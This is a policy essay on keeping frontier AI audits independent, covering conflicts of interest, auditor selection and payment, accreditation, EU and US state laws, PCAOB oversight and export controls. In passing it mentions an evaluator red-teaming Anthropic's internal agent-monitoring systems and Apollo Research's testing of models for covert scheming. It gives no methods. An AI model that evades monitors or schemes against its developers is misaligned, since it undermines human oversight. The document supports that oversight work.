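Auditors can also lose their independence by working with the same client for too long. In the United States, the lead partner on a listed company's audit and the partner who reviews the work must step down after five years and stay off that company's audit for another five. No frontier AI audit has lasted nearly that long, so copying the rule would change nothing for now. Charnock and colleagues suggest changing the evaluators between reviews.

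When an audit firm rotates its staff, it loses knowledge that is slow to acquire. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. METR said some of them would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A replacement would have to learn that infrastructure first. Where a firm has too few people to rotate, Charnock et al. propose that staff who don't work inside the developer periodically review the findings. That seems better than rotation for a small organisation, provided the reviewers see the underlying evidence and not just a draft.

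Social ties are harder to screen for. *Key Institutional Considerations* quotes work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and frontier company staff, who often share friends and ideas about AI risk. The paper warns of a "monoculture" in which evaluators overlook the same things as company staff. It says evaluators should manage political and ideological conflicts too, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to measure them.

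Asking candidates what they believe about AI risk would probably fail, because they can easily guess which answers are wanted. It would also exclude people for having thought about the subject. Limiting the effect of beliefs on the result is more practical. Before testing, auditors can write down what evidence would count as a failure. They can also record how they got from the evidence to each conclusion. A firm can also put people who disagree about the risks on the same team.

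### A compromise for a small pool

A firm that applied all these rules strictly might have nobody left to staff an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose different rules for different roles. Lead auditors may hold no direct equity in the company under audit and must disclose indirect conflicts. Other people on the audit may hold equity if they disclose it. Where a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive, recent employees of a frontier developer can work as subcontractors with "a very specific technical remit", but not as leads. The report has to display any departure from normal practice prominently and justify it.

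Suppose the audit team needs to know whether a developer's records of computing use are complete. An engineer who left the company four months ago could explain how the logging system works and where it might miss a training run. The lead auditor would decide which records to pull, and someone without ties to the company would check them. This would let the team use the engineer's knowledge without relying on the engineer's opinion of the company.

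This rule is looser than AEF-1, which would have anyone with direct equity stand aside, whatever their role. The two documents share some writers, and staff of METR and AVERI helped write both. Apollo Research, another evaluator, also contributed to the looser proposal. These contributors know better than most how few qualified people there are, but some of their organisations would also find it easier to staff audits under the looser rule. Disclosure at least lets the relying party decide. A developer's board might accept a shareholder on the team, while a rival government almost certainly would not.

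A firm could also evade the rule by appointing a lead with no conflicts and having a conflicted subcontractor do the actual auditing. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rule, so it is not a decisive objection to theirs. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, since signatures have improved results in financial auditing.

Signing gives the lead auditor a personal reason to check the work, but a signature doesn't show who did the work. A lead who lacks the subcontractor's expertise may also sign in good faith something they can't judge. The report could reduce this risk by stating who performed and who reviewed each test. An oversight body could also question the lead without the subcontractor present.

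### What METR, Apollo Research and AVERI disclose

Under its published conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to reduce conflicts and, in its reports on companies, discloses any that remain. *Why donate?* describes independent funding as part of how METR keeps its research accurate. In her post, Barnes acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Its donation rules seem to have become stricter since that post, in which she said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's current donation page, which mentions work from 2026, lists a complete ban on such gifts.

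The ban only partly addresses the objections of METR's critics, who object to its ties to Anthropic's investors as well as to Anthropic's staff. On its face, the ban does not exclude a wealthy investor who works elsewhere. METR could resolve much of this criticism by publishing its largest donors' holdings in AI companies, if the donors agreed. Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, which is common in this field and matters less each year.

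Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published joint research on a training method meant to reduce scheming. This tie is public, and the work is a large part of why Apollo is qualified to examine OpenAI's models now. If California's ban on self-review applied here, Apollo could probably still test whether a new model schemes, but someone else should judge whether the method it and OpenAI studied is adequate.

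AVERI, where Brundage works, develops standards for audits. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that former OpenAI staff founded it. AVERI has said that it accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier companies, other than executives. METR's present rule would forbid donations from current staff. Brundage has defended these donors as insiders who want more accountability, which is plausible. AVERI doesn't issue verdicts on particular developers, but it influences what future auditors have to do, so a bias in its standards could affect many audits at once.

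### A worked example

Suppose a firm with $20 million in annual revenue is offered a $3 million audit of an unlisted developer. It proposes a team of eight, two of whom own shares in the developer. If the $20 million already includes the audit, the developer provides exactly 15% of the firm's revenue. If the audit is new business, total revenue rises to $23 million and the developer provides 13%.

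| Rule | The $3 million fee | The two shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Allowed if it does not depend on the results; the firm discloses its financial dependence | Both stand aside |
| SEC Rule 2-01 | No percentage limit; the fee may not depend on the findings | Both sell their shares before the engagement starts, or stay off the audit |
| Accountants' fee benchmarks | Above 10% but within 15% | Not covered |
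| Small-pool compromise | The firm avoids "material" dependence, which has no agreed figure | Neither may lead; both may take part if they disclose their shares |
| Illinois audit law | No percentage limit; the fee may not depend on the results | The report discloses the conflict; the law leaves it unclear whether staff shares count as the firm's own financial interest |
| California auditor rules | A problem if it would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity | The same test applies |

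The firm's safest choice is to replace both shareholders, or proceed with six people if they have the necessary skills. If one of the two is the only biologist, the firm could use the compromise and give that person a narrow, disclosed task, but it could no longer claim to have followed AEF-1. If the other left the developer seven months ago after running some of the safety tests now under audit, California's 12-month bar would exclude them even if they sold every share.

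With $20 million of other revenue, the firm could charge the developer up to about $2.2 million and keep the fee within 10% of its total revenue, or about $3.5 million and keep it within 15%. An extra $1 million consulting contract from the developer would raise its share of the firm's revenue to 16.7%, and might also require the firm to audit its own advice. The firm should turn down such a contract. Before it signs the audit contract, it should find out whether the developer expects to offer one.

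## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit firm can pass every conflict-of-interest check and still have a reason to go easy on a developer, because it wants the developer to hire it again. The checks mostly cover existing ties, but this incentive comes from the audit contract itself, under which the developer picks the auditor, agrees the fee and later decides whether to renew.

Letting developers choose and pay their auditors can distort results even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose two equally honest firms offer to audit a developer that is behind schedule. One is known for asking for more documents, and the other for finishing on time. The developer will probably choose the quicker firm, and so will the next developer. After a few years the more demanding firm has lost most of its clients, although neither firm changed a finding. Illinois bans fees that depend on an audit's results,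 but a developer can still drop an auditor whose results it disliked.

Even a non-profit that charges nothing may soften its findings to keep its access to a developer's models. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AEF-1 standard for not addressing this pressure or the job offers that an evaluator receives during an evaluation. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who was behind California's two new auditor laws, has also pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

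### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's environmental regulator. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves.

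The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, despite safeguards that were good on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

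The researchers moved a randomly chosen half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

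Late in the trial, the researchers also back-checked some plants that were still under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were. The auditors had also reported 73% of these readings as just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but the back-checks found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors had overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points.

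The new system cut that overstatement by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. This suggests that the new terms changed what auditors reported, and did not simply attract more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

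Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants.

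The trial can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. The economists expected the parts to depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central pool would not stop plants from picking lenient ones if plants still chose their auditors. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor could take a side payment, or keep the fee and invent the readings. Two comparisons give some evidence on individual parts, though it is weaker than the main result because neither was randomised. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors who had recently been back-checked at an old-system plant reported more accurately at such plants.

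Gujarat's regulator approved a reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a non-profit that supported the trial. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the assignments. The plants still pay the auditors, but the fee is fixed. 3ie attributes the reform partly to unusual local conditions, including a court order that had created the audits and broad agreement, even among plants and auditors, that the old system was failing.

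In an AI version of the back-check, a second team would rerun some of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model and reread some of the same records. This could show whether the auditor had done the work. It would be less useful for judging whether a safety policy is adequate, since two careful teams might disagree. Honest reports may also have less effect in AI, because developers face no penalty for ignoring the White House accord.

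### Who else could choose or pay

Perhaps the smallest change would be to let a committee of independent directors choose the auditor. Listed US companies have had to do this for their financial audits since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The White House accord already requires a board committee to receive the auditors' reports, so that committee could easily hire the auditors too. It could then stop a head of research from replacing an auditor who threatened to delay a launch. But directors answer to shareholders, who may also want the launch. The arrangement therefore works for an audit the board commissions for itself, but gives outsiders much less assurance.

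A regulator could instead keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each developer, either by choosing the best fit or by drawing at random from those without conflicts of interest. Auditors would then gain nothing from a reputation for leniency. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, studied audit regimes in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. They expect auditors chosen by the audited company to be lenient in the hope of being selected again, and publicly appointed auditors to compete on quality. These are idealised types, and the study did not measure how well each regime worked.

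Auditors could be paid from a common pool. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each frontier company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. Even $10 million would pay for several AAL-2 audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose the assessors as well as pay them. If developers still chose the assessors, the assessors would still compete to please them. The plan's main weakness is that contributions are voluntary, so a company unhappy with its assessor could threaten to leave. A compulsory levy would prevent this but would need legislation.

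Governments could also pay for audits or carry them out. Public funding would make auditors depend on a government instead of the developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to examine developers from the start, perhaps with help from accredited private verifiers later. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests and that private firms do security and governance audits under public oversight. They estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the US or EU might need hundreds of staff. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, but its American counterpart has far fewer resources.

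In principle, philanthropic grants avoid dependence on both. Koivula and Tlaie think such grants are too small and unpredictable to support the field. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A philanthropic fund could limit its donors' influence by letting someone else choose the auditor.

### Verifiers that compete for developers' business

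A popular proposal in the United States would let developers choose their auditors, but only from private "independent verification organizations" licensed by the state. The state would set safety goals, and the organizations would compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* credits the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield with developing the idea, under the name "regulatory markets". Fathom, a non-profit, has turned a version into model legislation. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a developer in court but not fully protect it from liability.

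Supporters argue that private specialists understand frontier AI better than legislators do, and that rules written into law soon go out of date. Competing verifiers could keep improving their methods. Fathom says the verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes because a government could withdraw their licences.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal version in July 2026. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over the same period would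 also need an annual compliance audit, on terms much like those in Illinois. Developers would still choose their own verifiers and auditors, but according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry.

Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank went to another. The government certified the agencies, but the penalties came years later and never threatened their survival. Duflo and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by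 investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

The threat of losing a licence would be a better deterrent if failures came to light quickly. In AI, a lenient verifier could collect fees for years before a catastrophe exposed it, and might never be exposed if the developer was lucky.

Scholl thinks random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. Building on the Gujarat bonus, a regulator could keep some of that competition by giving more work, or better pay, to verifiers whose findings held up when a second team checked them. Verifiers would then compete to be accurate, although this would only work for findings that someone can check fairly objectively.

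### Insurance

AI Frontiers proposes making developers carry liability insurance instead. Because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, it has a reason to commission a demanding audit and choose the auditor itself. The German inspection bodies known as TÜV are a precedent. Koivula and Tlaie trace them to a brewery explosion in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers.

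Boiler explosions were local and happened often enough for insurers to learn from them, but an AI catastrophe might have no precedent and affect many countries at once. It could also cost far more than any policy would pay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its policy pays out at most $500 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $500,000. A $1 million audit that halved the risk for a year would prevent $50 million of expected damage but save the insurer $250,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to pay for it.

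Insurance would work better for smaller and more frequent harms, such as fraud or faulty code. A developer could still shop for an insurer with weaker audit requirements, unless the law set a minimum standard. Insurers may also prefer to avoid AI altogether. Some have sought to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on these requests quickly. Developers will also have little to insure unless they are legally liable for the harm they cause.

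### The costs of assigning auditors

Assigning auditors stops developers from shopping around, but it can produce a poor match. Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms doing broadly similar work. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised, so a random draw could send experts in biological weapons to investigate whether a model deceives its developer. One solution is to assign only the lead auditor, who can subcontract to specialists. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, as it does with a frontier developer.

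Assignment may also be slow. Stein and colleagues describe public tendering as inflexible, and a developer could release a new model while officials were still comparing bids. A regulator could avoid this by appointing auditors for several years at a time, before it knew which models they would examine.

Political influence is harder to prevent. Whoever controls the list of auditors can leave out any they dislike, and Trump administration officials already distrust evaluators with ties to effective altruism. A government keen to help its own developers could list only undemanding firms. Drawing names at random, as Gujarat's software does, prevents officials from choosing a particular company's auditor, but it doesn't make the list itself fair. Published criteria and a right of appeal for rejected firms would help. A foreign government might still distrust any list drawn up by the developer's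 home country.

No US authority currently assigns auditors to frontier developers, so an audit team has to protect its independence through its contract. It could ask for a fixed three-year term, with the whole fee held by a third party from the start and guaranteed access to every model released during the term. Only the developer's independent directors should be able to dismiss the team, and they should have to publish their reasons. The team might still be tempted to go easy on the developer to win a second contract. Banning renewal would remove that temptation, but the developer might then struggle to find another qualified auditor.

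## Accrediting auditors at home and abroad

An audit team can write protections into its contract, but few people who rely on the audit will see it. A hospital in Singapore considering an American model can't check whether the developer was free to dismiss the auditors, or whether an auditor owns shares in the developer. Accreditation means the hospital doesn't have to investigate this itself. An authority compares the auditing body with a published standard of competence and impartiality, and can withdraw its recognition if the body falls short.

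One kind of AI audit already has a complete system for accrediting auditors and recognising their accreditation abroad. It assesses a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which a company handles AI risk. A developer that wants a certificate hires a certification body to do the audit. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, assesses the certification body against a separate standard for auditors, reading its files and accompanying it on some audits. Accreditation bodies in other countries evaluate UKAS and ANAB in turn, and bodies that pass these evaluations accept one another's accreditations.

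The developer pays the certification body, which pays the accreditation body. In the United States several accreditation bodies compete, so a certification body could look for a lenient accreditation body, much as a developer might look for a lenient certification body. EU law prevents this by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with those of other member states.

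### What the ISO standards require

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems, and so to ISO/IEC 42001 audits. It allows clients to pay for their own audits but treats this as a potential threat to impartiality. The certification body has to analyse its sources of income and show that commercial pressure isn't affecting its judgement. It may not sell advice on management systems, and anyone who has advised a client on its system must stay off that client's audit for two years. Someone who took no part in the audit must make the final decision on the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, builds on these rules for AI, mainly by adding requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI and the time they spend on the audit.

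An auditor certifying a product, such as a particular model, would come under ISO/IEC 17065, which bars it from designing, making or distributing the product, or advising the client on it. The auditor also needs a mechanism, often a committee, through which clients, consumers and other interested parties can oversee its impartiality without any one of them dominating.

ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine specific items such as boilers. Its 2012 edition divides them into types according to their independence. A type A body may not design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the items it inspects. A type B body is a separate part of an organisation that does some of these things, and inspects only for that organisation. A developer's in-house testing team could therefore seek accreditation as a type B body, so customers should ask which type an "accredited" inspector is. Read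 literally, the type A rule could also exclude an evaluator that uses a developer's model in its own research.

None of these standards limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, or sets a rule on nationality. Accreditation under them also doesn't show that an auditor can find a dangerous capability. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might confirm that a developer has a procedure for testing biological risks, that somebody is responsible for it, and that staff followed it, even if the tests were too easy to reveal any danger. METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey by looking at how the questions were worded and how the answers had changed, which goes well beyond checking that a survey took place.

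An accreditation body could assess frontier audits only against a standard that described them. Brundage and colleagues found that no criteria for these audits were universally accepted or detailed enough.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, outside "notified bodies" authorised by member states must assess some high-risk systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or form part of a medical device. Providers of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education assess themselves. These rules don't cover frontier models as such, which come under separate duties for general-purpose models.

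The independence rules in Article 31 would still be a useful model for frontier audits. A notified body must be independent of the system's provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The rule on competitors would cover an auditor with a large stake in a rival developer, a conflict that AEF-1 and the US financial rules largely do not cover. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems, or do consultancy work that conflicts with their independence, but they may use an assessed system that they need for their own operations. If a similar rule applied to frontier models, METR could probably keep using Claude in its research, but Accenture would struggle to qualify as Anthropic's auditor while the two run a joint business group.

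Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to be a legal entity established under a member state's law, but doesn't restrict the nationality of its owners or staff. A company in Munich with a Chinese parent could therefore apply, while an auditor based in California could not.

A Californian auditor would have to qualify under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, which admits auditing bodies from outside the EU on two conditions. The EU must have an agreement with the country where the body is legally established, and the body must meet the requirements of Article 31 or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Even an auditor that meets the second condition therefore depends on its government to negotiate an agreement. The EU has no agreement of this kind with China. Its agreements with the United States, Japan and several other countries cover listed groups of products, and AI is not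 yet known to be among them.

The EU has postponed the obligations that would give notified bodies most of their work. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the amending regulation's entry into force to 27 July 2026. Under the political agreement behind it, as summarised in AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI used as a safety component from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late technical standards and the slow creation of national assessment frameworks among the reasons for the delay.

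The number of bodies notified so far is unclear, but it is probably very small. As of June 2026, only 9 of the 27 member states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the office that authorises notified bodies, and six had designated neither (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports the same problem for bodies that want to assess medical devices containing AI.

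In March the Dutch accreditation council accredited DEKRA, a German certification company, to assess biometric systems. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* (2026) called DEKRA the first body with such an accreditation. But accreditation only supports an application to become a notified body. Auditors with the final authorisation appear on the list that the Commission must publish and keep current under Article 35, which DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies* reproduces.

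### Licensing verifiers in the United States

American states are creating their own forms of recognition. California's register of AI auditors involves the lightest check. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor supplies information about itself, pays a fee and receives a number that it must display in its advertising. The public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Registration doesn't appear to require a competence test. Under certain conditions, licensed accountants are exempt from some of the law's disclosure and independence rules because the state's accountancy board already supervises them.

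California's other new law, SB 813, comes closer to accreditation. By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organizations and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must show their expertise and explain their proposed tests. The agency must consider whether applicants are free of "operational or management dependence" on the companies they assess, although those companies may pay them at market rates. Each organization must report annually any changes in its funding or governance that bear on its independence. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), also directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, so ISO accreditation may well help an applicant.

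Legislators weakened the scheme considerably before passing it. CalMatters shows that in an early version the attorney general would have designated verifiers for renewable three-year terms. The verifiers would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. The final law does not provide for these certificates, and the agency must state that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive.

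Elsewhere there are mostly bills and studies. Virginia legislators considered a bill that would have required verifiers to get a licence from the state's information technology agency (Virginia General Assembly, 2026). But the law that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April only orders a study of the idea (Tech Jack Solutions). Fathom (2026), which promotes the licensing model, still celebrated the law as a first step.

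A bill published by the Ohio Legislature would have the attorney general license verifiers, who would have to disclose their funding and explain how they would stay independent. LegiPlex's *Minnesota House Bill HF4544* (2026) lists a similar licensing bill, introduced in March. A bill on the New York State Senate website would require officials to review their rules for verifiers every year and update them as needed, for instance to keep up with market changes. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot scheme.

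In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that DLA Piper (2026) describes, would both license verifiers nationally. A single federal licence would save verifiers from applying state by state, but one badly run licensing office could then let weak auditors work anywhere in the country.

Illinois has the opposite problem, since it requires annual audits but doesn't license auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) criticizes the law for relying on a profession that does not exist. If the state sets no criteria before the requirement takes effect in 2028, developers will in practice decide which auditors are competent.

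### Assessment firms call for accreditation

The White House accord does not require accreditation either. Executives of assessment firms want it to require accreditation or something similar, and their firms sell the services that such a rule would favour. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could both satisfy the accord with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that offers accredited AI assurance. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work, and recommends accreditation "where appropriate" as one more way to verify competence and impartiality.

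Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which sells cybersecurity and compliance audits, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that an auditor paid by its client will always look less than impartial. Sullivan wants accreditors to oversee auditors and make sure everyone follows the same rules. Shea Brown, the head of the AI assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation before anything else, because clients can't tell which firms can do the work. *I audit tech companies for a living*, a November 2026 Federal News Network commentary published under Sullivan's name, argues that a credible audit market also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

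This last argument is sound, and it also describes how Sullivan's firm would benefit. An accreditation requirement would raise costs for every auditor, but large firms that already hold ISO accreditations would find it easier to meet than a small non-profit would. Accreditors using today's standards could approve a firm that is very good at checking paperwork and turn away one highly skilled at breaking into a developer's monitoring systems. Desai partly concedes the point, writing that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Until there is a standard for frontier audits, it would be safer to require accreditation only for lead auditors and let them subcontract to unaccredited specialists.

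Brundage and colleagues propose a similar accreditation programme, with a basic tier for AI, audit methods and ethics, and further endorsements in fields such as biosecurity or the control of AI systems. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit. The programme would also train academics, who have many of the necessary skills and often fewer ties to developers.

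### A PCAOB for AI

Accreditors mostly review an auditor's procedures and a sample of its work. In the United States, auditors of listed companies also answer to a much more powerful overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB, a non-profit, writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms, and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory levy, so an audit firm can't withhold payment if it objects to the inspector.

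Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body for AI that would set standards, accredit auditors, revoke the accreditation of bad ones and refer serious violations to the authorities. As a non-profit, it could pay higher salaries than the government does. A government would give final approval to its standards. The body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. In his Fortune article *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) also prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

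An AI overseer would have far fewer audits to inspect than the PCAOB does, and with six companies in the accord it could inspect them all. But its inspectors would need to know as much as the auditors and would come from the same small pool. The overseer would also need the auditors' working papers. Illinois makes developers keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but a report alone won't show whether the auditor ran a test properly.

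The PCAOB is also less independent of the government than its non-profit status suggests. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. In 2025 the SEC's new chair asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and transfer its work to the SEC. The proposal failed in the Senate, and the PCAOB was still operating in September 2026 under a new chair, Jim Logothetis (interviewed in Hood 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). A foreign government would have little reason to trust an AI overseer that the US government could reshape so easily. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that several governments appoint and remove the overseer's board members, and that its funding come from varied sources.

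### How American inspectors gained access to Chinese audit firms

The PCAOB has already faced the problem of trusting auditors under a rival state's jurisdiction. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States has to accept PCAOB inspections, wherever the firm is based. For years the Chinese authorities blocked inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and the secrecy of audit files. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, turned out to have invented more than $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row.

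In December 2021 the PCAOB formally declared that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, which put more than 100 companies at risk of losing their US listings. In August 2022 it signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Under the agreement, the PCAOB would choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese side. Its inspectors would see complete working papers but could not take away certain sensitive items, such as personal data. They could also interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

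The PCAOB then tested the agreement before accepting that it worked. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and found serious deficiencies in seven of them. In December 2022 the board withdrew its declaration, and Congress shortened the three-year period to two. The withdrawal still appears to stand, but the PCAOB can reverse it if China obstructs inspections again.

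The EU instead recognised China's system of audit oversight as equivalent to its own in 2011. Mutual recognition is much cheaper because each side relies on the other's regulator and sends no inspectors. Accreditation bodies do the same for ISO certificates, and China's national body, CNAS, has long taken part in their arrangements. This works well enough for factory quality systems. But the Americans found the deficiencies of 2022 because they insisted on reading the files themselves, and a government that fears what a foreign AI developer is building would probably insist on doing the same.

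The American success is a limited precedent. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which may have kept the most sensitive files from the inspectors. A frontier AI developer with defence contracts has more in common with PetroChina than with an ordinary consumer business. The United States could also threaten to shut Chinese companies out of its stock markets, but China has no similar leverage over the leading American AI developers, most of which don't offer their models there.

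China could offer reciprocity instead. Its inspectors would examine the working papers of an American developer's auditor, and American inspectors would do the same for a Chinese developer's auditor. Neither side's inspectors would need access to the other country's models. The papers would still contain secrets, such as weaknesses in a developer's security, so the two governments would have to agree in advance on which pages the inspectors could read but not copy.

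## When the law keeps foreign nationals off the team

The law may keep even an accredited auditor with no conflicts of interest from seeing the evidence. US export rules restrict what an American developer can show to foreigners, including those who live and work in the United States. If an engineer in San Francisco explains controlled technology to a British auditor, the conversation legally counts as an export to Britain, known as a deemed export.

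Two agencies administer most of these rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers items with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department covers military items under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

### How a conversation becomes an export

The Commerce rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and mainly restrict technology on a published control list. According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, published information is exempt, and so is fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily share. Auditors can seldom rely on these exemptions, because they mostly work with unpublished material under confidentiality terms. But much of that material, such as board minutes or a staff survey, probably does not meet the definition of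 technology.

For a deemed export to occur, the foreign auditor must also receive the technology. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways this can happen. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, citing a 2016 BIS rule, that potential access is not enough and that a brief look at an item may not be either. An auditor who walks past a rack of servers has probably received nothing. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, showing a foreign person source code, which programmers write and read, can be a deemed export, but handing over object code, which the computer runs, cannot.

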